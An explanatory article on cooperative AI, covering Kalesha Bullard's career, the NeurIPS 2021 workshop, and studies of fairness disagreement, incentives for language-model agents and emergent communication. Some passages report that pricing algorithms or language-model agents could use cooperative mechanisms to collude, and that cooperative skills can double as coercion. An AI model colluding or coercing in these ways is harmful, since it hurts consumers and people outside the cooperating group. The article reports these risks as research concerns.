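# Kalesha Bullard on cooperative AI and the NeurIPS 2021 Cooperative AI workshop

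## What cooperative AI is and how Bullard came to it

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents find ways to improve their joint welfare. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal, including people, programs and robots. A group of researchers, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed cooperative AI as a separate field in 2020. Kalesha Bullard, a computer scientist, works on one part of the field, studying how artificial agents learn to communicate and coordinate with one another.

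*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driving. A car in busy traffic needs to cross several lanes, and the driver in the next lane would make room if the car kept moving across and did not settle in front of her. This would suit both drivers, but it can fail if she misjudges what the other driver wants, misses his signal, or doubts that he will move on once he is in her lane. Human drivers coordinate with indicators, waves and eye contact. Self-driving cars that coordinated well with one another have struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at an intersection.

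### Two obstacles to cooperation

Sometimes the parties want different things, or want the same thing but cannot agree on how to do it. A remedy for one of these problems may be useless for the other.

The usual model of conflicting interests is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. When two lanes of traffic merge into one, for example, cooperating might mean taking turns and defecting might mean pushing in. Dafoe and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the row player's number first.

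| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting earns half a point more either way. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 0, when they could have earned 1 each by cooperating. More talk would not help, because both players already know everything about the game and neither has a reason to keep a promise.

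Suppose two drivers meet on a road in a country without traffic laws. Neither cares whether to keep left or right, as long as both do the same. A match is worth 1 to each driver and a mismatch 0.

| | Column keeps left | Column keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by switching alone. They are also equally good, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. Drivers who each toss a coin to choose a side will match half the time, but a driver used to the left and a driver used to the right will mismatch every time. Agents trained separately have much the same problem, since each may score perfectly with its own training partner and fail with a stranger. Researchers call success at such a first meeting zero-shot coordination, and Bullard's work on communication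 is largely about it.

A fine of more than half a point for defecting would solve the prisoner's dilemma above, but it wouldn't help the drivers on the lawless road, who have no wish to defect. They need a single word, "left", that both understand. A shared vocabulary is itself a convention that two parties have to match on, so communication is part of the problem as well as a way to solve it. The organizers of the NeurIPS 2021 workshop, which Bullard helped to run, also separated incentives from coordination. They wrote on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* page that common conventions, language and division of labour remain very difficult to establish even where everyone agrees to cooperate.

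### The 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors. Allan Dafoe was then at the University of Oxford, and Kate Larson was at both DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. The other six, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Thore Graepel, Edward Hughes, Joel Z. Leibo and Kevin R. McKee, were all at DeepMind. Bullard is not listed as an author or named in the acknowledgements. She also did not co-write the 2021 follow-up in *Nature*, judging by its entry in the bibliography of *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

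The case for making cooperative AI a separate field starts from the fact that, by 2020, the celebrated results in multi-agent research had come from games of pure conflict such as chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are mathematically convenient because the best strategy against a worst-case opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, and a linear program can find it in polynomial time. But they give an agent no opportunity to learn to cooperate, and they are rare among possible games. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each if we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player typically gives at least one pair a reason to team up.

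Dafoe and colleagues checked whether research leaned towards conflict by counting citations and sorting papers by keyword, a method they call a rough proxy. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. The figures show a tilt towards conflict, but they are weak support for any stronger claim of neglect, because even in machine learning at least 85% of those citations were to work outside the conflict category.

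The authors anticipate the objection that the proposed field, which ranges from auction design to translation software, is too broad. They see a research field as a bet about which conversations will be productive, and they think the existing strands of research lacked a common problem, a shared vocabulary and regular contact with the sciences that study human cooperation. They add that cooperation depends on inherited conventions and protocols, so a poor convention that spreads with early AI systems may be hard to dislodge later.

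They draw a stricter line between cooperative AI and alignment, the work of making an AI system's behaviour fit the intentions and values of the people it affects. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a human principal and a machine that ought to serve that person. Cooperative AI is mainly a "horizontal" problem among several principals, whose preferences all count and are taken as given. On this account, the owner of a perfectly aligned assistant still has to deal with everyone else's assistants. Bullard later questioned how far the two problems can be separated.

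Most of the paper is about four capabilities that cooperation requires. The first is understanding. Suppose two researchers are choosing between problems C and D. One will work on C whatever happens, while the other is happy with either as long as they collaborate. If the flexible researcher does not know her colleague's preference, she may choose D, leaving both worse off. Knowing the preference is enough to prevent this.

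Even parties who know the payoffs sometimes need to communicate to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately. In the paper's version, each hunter's payoff is 1 for hunting the stag together, 0 for hunting hare, and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter who thinks her partner is 50% likely to join her has an expected payoff of −0.1 from hunting the stag, so she hunts hare. She needs to be about 55% confident in him before the stag is the better choice. If her partner can say "stag" and she understands, the problem disappears, because if he expects her to believe him, it is in his interest to do as he said. Machines may have to develop a vocabulary first. One approach is emergent communication, in which agents develop a signalling code during training because it helps them earn reward. Dafoe and colleagues report that such codes typically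 lack features of human language such as compositionality, the building of complex meanings out of simpler parts, and they expect the approach to suit communication between machines better than communication with people.

Communication is much less useful when interests diverge. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. If one announces that she is going straight, the other can pretend not to have heard. But if she can commit, by visibly binding herself to going straight, his best reply is to swerve. Commitments that depend on the other party's behaviour are more powerful and harder to construct. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who could bind himself to cooperate if and only if the other does would leave her with a choice between a payoff of 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she doesn't. American states are attempting something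 similar with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which each promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

Dafoe and his co-authors use "institutions" broadly, for everything from unwritten norms to courts and constitutions. They count repeated play as an institution in some circumstances, and it is an example of how changing the rules can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma above there is a probability *δ* of another, and that each player stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. A defector gains 0.5 now and gives up 1 in every later round, an expected loss of *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Defecting therefore no longer benefits a player once *δ* reaches one third. If both players know in advance which round is the last, however, cooperation can fail, because neither has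 a reason to cooperate in that round, and so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, spoke at the first Cooperative AI workshop in December 2020, for which Dafoe and his co-authors had prepared their paper. In his abstract, printed in the programme by Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020), *Cooperative AI*, he distinguished reaching a good outcome under given rules from designing better rules, and found it less clear how AI could contribute to the design.

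Dafoe and colleagues do not assume that more cooperation is always good. It may harm people outside the cooperating group, as when reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another. Firms can also collude, and Dafoe and colleagues cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise that risk even if the firms don't communicate explicitly. Coercion is perhaps the most awkward case because it draws on the same skills as cooperation. Understanding someone's preferences also reveals what would hurt them, and whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible too. Cooperation often relies on punishment, as legal contracts do, so it may be difficult to train cooperative skills without also training coercive ones.

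In response to these worries, the authors hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. They argue that such gains help the cooperators by definition, and that mutual gains in coercive skill will often cancel out, as when two chess players train equally hard. They add that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones. But coercive gains cancel out only if they are evenly spread, which nobody can guarantee when a few companies build the most capable systems. The historical argument suffers from selection bias, since we can see only the structures that lasted. The authors leave open when the harms to outsiders outweigh the benefits.

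### Bullard's route into the field

Bullard completed a PhD in computer science at Georgia Tech in 2019, under Sonia Chernova, with a dissertation on robots that learn by questioning human teachers. She then took a postdoctoral post at Facebook AI Research and moved into multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training of several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. Her first recorded role in the Cooperative AI workshops was as a reviewer for the first one, as listed on the Cooperative AI Foundation's page *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2020). The call for papers for the next, *NEURIPS 2021 WORKSHOP* (2021), lists her on the organizing committee, still affiliated with Facebook. By September 2022 she had joined DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) lists the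 team's members, who also included Bachrach, Hughes, Larson and McKee, four of the eight people who wrote the agenda. She was a research scientist at DeepMind when she gave the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025).

Bullard's dissertation, *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning* (2019), already treats learning as a joint activity. A robot that has to pack a lunchbox must first find out what counts as a fruit or a main dish in that kitchen. Its human partner may be a poor teacher, and even a good one cannot keep track of what the robot has learned. Bullard therefore had the robot ask questions. It could ask for the name of an object, an example of a category, or advice on which features to attend to, and it had to decide when a question was worth the teacher's time.

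The last of the dissertation's studies was also published as Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova (2019), *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner*. In it, the learner learned to weigh these considerations from three sessions in which an expert asked the questions. The researchers then tested it on a lunch-preparation task under four combinations of small and large limits on time and questions. It beat every rival method in three of them and tied with the closest one in the fourth, where time was ample and questions were scarce. In one run with generous limits, it asked 134 questions, while two rivals that could not take the limits into account asked 22 and 9. The evidence is fairly thin, since the expert was one of the researchers and each learning curve averages five runs.

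Concern for the teacher's time also explains her change of direction. In the abstract of a March 2021 talk, *Learning through Interaction in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Bullard wrote that people's time and attention are limited and that collecting data from them can be slow and costly. Artificial agents can learn from one another instead, even if all of them are novices, provided that the task has enough structure and what they learn carries over to new settings. Her biography for the talk says that all her research up to then was about agents with shared goals. Her early work therefore dealt almost entirely with situations like the matching game, whereas the 2020 agenda had called for more attention to mixed motives, where trust and deception matter.

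## The NeurIPS 2021 workshop and Bullard's part in it

The second Cooperative AI workshop took place online on 14 December 2021 as part of NeurIPS. The emailed call for papers, *NEURIPS 2021 WORKSHOP*, lists five organizers: Edward Hughes (DeepMind), Natasha Jaques (Google Brain and UC Berkeley), Jakob Foerster (Oxford), Kalesha Bullard (Facebook AI Research) and Noam Brown (Facebook AI Research). *Meetup @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), a programme list from the research community MD4SG, adds a sixth, Charlotte Smith.

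Later pages list Bullard under DeepMind because she was about to move there from Facebook. The archive page of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in the field, lists the organizers' later employers, so it also lists Brown under OpenAI. The foundation sponsored the workshop along with DeepMind and the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. One of its trustees, Allan Dafoe, sat on the workshop's panel. He was first author of the 2020 agenda and had since moved to DeepMind.

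Bullard was the workshop's program chair. She sent out the call for papers on the committee's behalf and moderated the hour-long live panel in the afternoon. The panellists were Dafoe, Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon University, Chris Amato of Northeastern University and Elizabeth Adams, an AI ethics adviser at Stanford. The timetable of the Cooperative AI Workshop (2021) lists four short talks and closing remarks by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield after the panel. NeurIPS's official entry, *(Live) Panel Discussion*, lists the participants but has no abstract. There is no known transcript, and so no record of what Bullard thought of the panel's questions. The committee set the workshop's themes, and nothing shows which of them she proposed.

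The call also advertised a mentorship scheme. Researchers with less than three years of doctoral work could sign up for help with a paper they planned to submit. The organizers would match each of them with a senior researcher, who would spend one or two hours giving feedback on the method and the draft. If there were too few mentors, people from underrepresented groups would have priority. There were already too few when Bullard sent the call, and she asked experienced readers to volunteer.

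The day had six invited talks, including ones by Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution, Ariel Procaccia on democracy and randomness, and Dorsa Sadigh on conventions between people and AI systems. The archive lists 35 papers, all reviewed double-blind. The organizers named four of them best papers and gave each a fifteen-minute talk.

### Two themes and four capabilities

The organizers chose two themes: how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate, and how those systems can coordinate once they have one. The first theme concerned general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The organizers wanted algorithms that do well in these games and also encourage others to cooperate, and they mentioned traffic and bargaining as uses. Their main example for the second theme was zero-shot coordination, which they saw as a step towards fully cooperative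 AI.

The 2020 agenda had instead divided the field into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding and communication belong mostly to the coordination theme, while commitment and institutions belong mostly to the incentive theme, because a binding promise or a fine changes which action benefits an agent most. This grouping is approximate, since Dafoe and colleagues count conventions such as driving on the left as institutions, although nobody gains by breaking them. The table sorts the topics on the workshop's website by the same two themes.

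| Capability in the 2020 agenda | Topics in the 2021 call | Closest theme |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Human cooperation, theory of mind, peer modelling and social cognition | Coordination |
| Communication | Multi-agent communication | Coordination |
| Commitment | Commitment problems; team formation, trust and reputation | Incentives |
| Institutions | Agent societies, organizations and institutions; markets and mechanism design | Incentives |
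| More than one | Agent cooperation; multi-agent learning; negotiation and bargaining; equilibrium computation; coordination among agents and with people | Both |

Most of these topics had been in the first workshop's call, by Graepel and colleagues. The additions were equilibrium computation and coordination, which explicitly included human partners and first meetings. Coordination with unfamiliar partners was not entirely new, since Peter Stone had spoken about it at the first workshop. The website also listed a topic on human cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe and want), but the email Bullard sent left it out.

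The 2021 call was narrower in other ways. The 2020 announcement had included questions about how machines could learn human preferences and how to build human norms and ethics into cooperative arrangements. Neither question is among the 2021 themes or topics, nor are the risks of collusion and coercion described in the agenda. Incentives were one of the two themes, in line with the agenda's recommendation of more work on mixed motives. But judging by their titles, none of the four best papers was mainly about persuading self-interested agents to cooperate.

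### When cooperative agents disagree about fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), one of the accepted papers, dealt with a problem that falls between the two themes. It studied agents that all want to cooperate but have different ideas of what a fair deal is. Dafoe was a co-author.

Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

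| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies each train an agent to play this game, and both want a fair outcome. The row player's company thinks the fairest outcome is the one with the largest total, so its agent picks Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. The column player's company cares most about whoever does worst, so its agent picks Stravinsky, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. Each agent would do well with a copy of itself, but when they play each other, both get 0 every time.

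Punishing defectors would not help, because neither agent is selfish and neither could gain by causing a mismatch. Each player loses something by giving way, so it matters which concert they agree on, unlike choosing a side of the road, where any agreed answer will do. A third option is to toss a coin that both can see, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 3 and the column player 1.5. This is the best choice under a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which is to maximize the product of the two payoffs. The product is 4.5 with the coin and 4 at either concert.

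Stastny and colleagues define a welfare function as a rule for ranking outcomes by everyone's payoffs. They require it to be impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. In a symmetric game, where one concert gives payoffs of (3, 2) and the other (2, 3), every impartial welfare function leads to a fair coin toss. Impartiality can also rule out some demands in asymmetric games. If the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function favours the second pair, even though the column player prefers it. The cases in between are harder because several answers are reasonable.

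To test whether learning agents fail in this way, Stastny and colleagues trained them on four games. The first two, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, are ordinary social dilemmas, in which the main obstacle is the temptation to defect. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is of the other player's colour. The third was the concert game above, played repeatedly. The fourth was a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can pick up "cooperation" coins only by moving onto them together, and one player gains more from them than the other. Each player can pick up "disagreement" coins of its own colour by itself. Always going for the cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff, but a player who cares about equality will think it fair for the one who gains less to take a disagreement coin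 sometimes.

The researchers used two training methods known to produce cooperation. In one, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns one policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and another that punishes. The agent switches to the punishing policy when it detects defection. The researchers then paired some agents with the partners they had trained with, and others with agents that had trained separately.

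In the two social dilemmas, agents that had trained separately usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly if they had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones. In the new Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents made the results worse by mistaking some of their partner's attempts at fairness for defection and punishing them.

The proposed remedy gives each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another welfare function on the list. If so, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that no welfare function on the list explains. In the concert game, coordination with this remedy failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

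The results in the new Coin Game were more uneven. Scores run from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best outcome under either principle. An agent that maximized the total and one that disliked inequality scored only 0.12 together. If the agent that disliked inequality accepted both principles, the score rose to 0.69, and if the other agent did so instead, it rose to 0.91. But when the two original agents swapped places, they scored 0.92 even though each still accepted only its own principle. A likely reason is that the agents conflict only when the player who gains less from the cooperation coins is also the one who wants compensation. Different principles may therefore cause no problem in some positions, and the average result for a pair of agents can hide this.

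The drawback of flexibility is that a flexible agent ends up following whatever principle a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a company that expects to meet flexible agents does best to send a stubborn one, and if both companies do this, they both get 0 again. Stastny and colleagues show that the problem is not specific to their method. If the column player's strategy is part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 2 and 2, the row player cannot get more than 2 against it, by the definition of an equilibrium. If the row player's strategy is part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 1, the column player cannot get more than 1 against it. So when these two strategies meet, each player gets at most what it would have had by giving way, and a strategy can exceed that limit only by becoming exploitable.

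The experiments give better evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, but companies that could gain from bluffing would be unlikely to disclose theirs. The researchers also wrote the list of principles and the rule for switching by hand. In the concert game, some agents trained to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. That is reasonable in a study of what happens when principles differ, but it means the experiments cannot show how often such differences would arise in practice.

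### Incentives for language models

Research on the incentive theme has since turned to agents built on large language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of changing a game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsored the 2021 workshop, helped fund the study.

The researchers used four social dilemmas. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the traveler's dilemma, two players name prices from $2 to $5, and whoever undercuts the other earns a bonus, so step-by-step reasoning drives both down to $2. In the trust game, an investor has a partner who may keep the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The players were six models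 released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each to maximize its own points.

They added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
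- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. A contract solves the prisoner's dilemma if, for instance, anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. A lone defector then gets 1 and the other player 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. Under repetition, the threat of lasting retaliation works as it did in the 2020 agenda's version of the game, but with these payoffs the chance of another round must be at least one half, compared with one third there. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that, with the right strategies, all four mechanisms can sustain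 any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and the fuller form of reputation, another round must also be likely enough. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too, so we can't predict from the proof what the models will do.

The table gives the average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

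| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. A model told to maximize its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma is following its instructions when it defects, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The more useful finding is that the mechanisms' results differed widely, even though the theory offers much the same guarantee for all of them. Selection removed the occasional cooperator when there was no mechanism, but favoured cooperation under the three mechanisms where the researchers could test it.

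Reputation did badly, apparently because the models did not use the records in the way the theory assumes. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, and they cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although a reputation is worth less then. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier because they state the new incentives openly, while a reputation system leaves the agent to interpret a history. He also stresses that the study tested particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might work better if agents could first agree on a norm for judging one another.

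The ranking is therefore provisional, and high scores are not always good for people outside the game, since the same mechanisms could help agents collude. The averages also do not show how the gains were shared. Under contracts, before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". All four dilemmas have one obvious cooperative outcome, so the benchmark does not test what happens when agents have to choose between several fair ones, as in the concert game.

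## Bullard's case for agents that can communicate with strangers

Bullard (2021) based a Stanford talk, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, on the expectation that AI agents will share their surroundings with people and other AI agents and need to exchange information with both. In the abstract of a University of Colorado colloquium talk that year, she said human experts give highly informative guidance, but because their time is scarce, she also wanted agents to learn from each other's feedback.

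Agents trained together usually develop a code that nobody else understands. Bullard's talks were about zero-shot communication, the form of zero-shot coordination in which the agents' signalling codes must match. She had also helped organize a NeurIPS workshop on the subject in 2020, a year before the Cooperative AI workshop made first meetings its main example of coordination.

### Why one code can stand out

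Suppose two robots need to convey three meanings, "go ahead", "wait" and "help", and can make three gestures that take equal effort. There are six equally good ways to give each meaning its own gesture. If each robot learned its code with a different partner, the chance that they learned the same one is 1/6. On average they will understand a third of each other's messages.

If "go ahead" makes up half of all messages, "wait" 30% and "help" 20%, and the gestures take 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, the codes are no longer equally good. The last column below shows the share of messages that would get through to a partner using the lowest-energy code.

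| Cost of "go ahead", "wait", "help" | Average cost | Messages understood |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.7 | 100% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.9 | 20% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2.1 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2.2 | 0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.3 | 30% |

Both robots do best when the gesture that takes the least energy stands for the most common meaning, so they can arrive at the same code without having met. This assumes that being understood is worth the energy. Otherwise, both would save energy by making that gesture every time.

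The table also shows why this is harder than it looks. A robot that settles for the second-best code spends only 0.1 more per message, which makes little difference with its own training partner, but it loses half its messages with a stranger who found the best code.

### Arms that signal by moving

In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard, Meier and colleagues tried the idea on simulated robot arms with four joints. In each round, a sender received a meaning such as "yes", "turn left" or "come here" and moved its joints for five time steps. An observer watched and guessed the meaning. Both received a reward if the guess was correct, but the sender lost some reward for the effort of changing its joints' speed. The researchers added noise to the movements so that the arms could not rely on differences too small to see.

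The meanings followed a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With five meanings, the frequencies are about 44%, 22%, 14%, 11% and 9%.

Training partners learned to understand each other almost perfectly, but no observer could immediately understand senders from other pairs. The researchers therefore trained a new observer on some of the senders and tested it on the rest. In one version the observer saw the whole movement, and in another it saw only how much energy the movement used.

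| Number of meanings | Always guessing the commonest | Observer sees the movement | Observer sees only the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| 10 | 34% | 30% | 61% |

The senders had put usable information into the energy of their movements, but the observer mostly failed to find it unless the researchers pointed it out. They also tried a warm-up phase in which senders first practised moving with little effort. With ten meanings, this raised the score for observers who saw the whole movement from 30% to 56%, but it lowered the score for those who saw only the energy from 61% to 56%. (The paper's introduction credits the 61% to runs with the warm-up, while its results table lists it under runs without.)

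Much of the trouble came from the rarer meanings. The most common meaning kept the lowest energy for nearly all of training, but with five meanings, the fourth and fifth most common kept changing places. Their frequencies differ by only two percentage points, so a sender loses very little by swapping them. The result is a qualified success at best, since the observer had already practised on similar senders and did best when told which feature mattered.

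### Finding the synonyms

The same five researchers then tried a simpler problem in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), replacing the arms with a fixed menu of signals. The agents never saw a list of penalties, but they incurred one for each signal they used in training. There were five meanings, with the same frequencies as before. One task had ten signals, each with a different penalty. The other had 17 signals, with one that carried the lowest penalty and four groups of four that had equal penalties within each group.

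The original problem returns when two gestures have the same cost. If raising the left arm and raising the right arm both cost 2, one pair of robots may use the left arm for "wait" and another pair the right. A robot that has only seen the left arm raised will not understand the right. The solution is to treat the two gestures as synonyms, so that a sender may use either and a receiver understands both.

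A training method called other-play does this. Hengyuan Hu and three colleagues, including Bullard's co-author Jakob Foerster, introduced it in 2020. Ordinary training looks for the two policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximizes the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)), where each φ is a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping left and right. An agent gains nothing by always choosing the left arm if its partner's labels may be swapped. But someone has to tell the agents which relabellings are allowed.

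Quasi-Equivalence Discovery is an algorithm for working them out:

1. Start by treating every signal as equivalent only to itself.
2. Train several sender-receiver pairs separately, using other-play with the equivalences known so far. In the first round this is just ordinary training.
3. Keep the best-performing pairs. The experiments kept the top 10%.
4. Compare these pairs two at a time, and search for a relabelling that turns one pair's code into the other's. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the relabelled code makes the same choices with the same probabilities.
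5. If the fit is close enough, add the relabelling to the list of equivalences.
6. Test each sender with receivers from other pairs. Stop if strangers do about as well as training partners, and otherwise go back to step 2 with the longer list.

The reasoning is that if identical training produces two equally good codes that differ only in their labels, nothing in the task favours either, so an agent should be ready for both. This approach is also much easier than searching the task for every possible symmetry, because only the symmetries that cause misunderstandings matter.

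The scores below are the average probability of a correct interpretation, first with training partners and then with strangers. Always guessing the most common meaning would score 0.44.

| Method | Ten signals: partners / strangers | 17 signals: partners / strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.95 / 0.24 |
| Ordinary training, best pairs only | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.57 |
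| Other-play, given the equivalences | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

With ten signals there is a single best code, and discarding the weaker pairs is enough to find it. The algorithm helps only when there are synonyms. It then performs as well as other-play that has been given the right answers, though it loses a little performance with familiar partners.

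These are very small problems, with one signal per message and single-layer networks. Bullard and colleagues also warn that the method depends on finding optimal codes. A slightly inferior code does little harm when agents communicate with partners they trained with, but here it can lead the algorithm to learn false equivalences, which it then uses in the next round of training.

### What strangers must already share

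The researchers also tested removing each of the two conditions that make one code stand out. When signals took no effort, success with strangers in the 17-signal task fell from 0.93 to 0.27. When all meanings were equally common, it fell to 0.20, the same as guessing at random among five meanings. In the robot example above, if the three meanings were equally common, every code would take an average effort of 2, so the robots would again have to choose among six equally good codes.

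So strangers do need common knowledge of how much effort each gesture takes and how often each message is sent, but not exact figures. The best code stays the same as long as the messages rank in the same order of frequency. If the order differs, reasoning carefully can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose that the second robot comes from a busier warehouse, where "wait" is the most common message and "go ahead" comes second. It gives "wait" the easiest gesture, and the two robots agree only on "help". They understand 20% of each other's messages, when random codes would have averaged 33%. The same confusion could arise if the second robot had a different body and found the first robot's easiest gesture hard to make.

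Bullard and colleagues chose energy because acting in the physical world takes energy for everyone, whereas a penalty might be added by only one designer. This is a good reason to prefer it, but the agents in these experiments were alike even though they had never interacted before. Their arms all had the same body, and they were all trained by the same method. Zero-shot coordination allows designers to agree on a training method in advance, as long as it isn't tailored to the particular task.

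### Does it work for people?

As predicted, more frequent words tend to be shorter in all 986 human languages tested in *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length*. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, found that people learning a miniature language also matched its words to their meanings efficiently. Bergen, Goodman and Levy (2012), in *That's what she (could have) said*, used a model to show that speakers and listeners who reason about each other can pair expressions that take more effort with improbable meanings, even without an established convention.

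This supports the idea that people feel the same pressures as Bullard's agents, but not that those pressures are enough for a first conversation. Finnish and Japanese both have short words for common things, but their speakers cannot understand each other. A language has many words of about the same length, so its speakers face the 17-signal problem on a much larger scale, and they solve it by learning the words from one another.

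The pattern also has exceptions, which may matter especially for gestures. *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation*, a study of picture-like signals, found no tendency for the more frequent ones to be simpler. A person who sees a robot arm point left will probably take it to mean "left", however little energy the movement used. Neither of the two papers on signalling tested agents with human partners.

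A code that resembles human language isn't necessarily one that humans can understand. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, which cites the paper on robot arms, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained agents to name colours while penalizing complicated codes. The agents developed vocabularies similar in size to human ones, and the researchers found similar colour-naming systems among 110 human languages. But each agent had trained only with its own partner.

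### Using a language that already exists

Agents can use a language that people already have instead of inventing a code. Bullard worked on this after moving to DeepMind. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, presents a way for people to explain in ordinary words how an agent should behave.

In a pilot study, an agent called Alice had to divide books, hats and balls with a partner called Bob. Ten people each chose a negotiating style for Alice, such as polite, considerate, stubborn or ambitious. Each person picked three of ten sample negotiations, said whether Alice had shown the chosen style in each, and briefly explained why. The language model GPT-3 then used these explanations to classify Alice's practice negotiations, and its yes-or-no answers became her reward. The researchers trained a second agent in the same way, but with the answers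 reversed.

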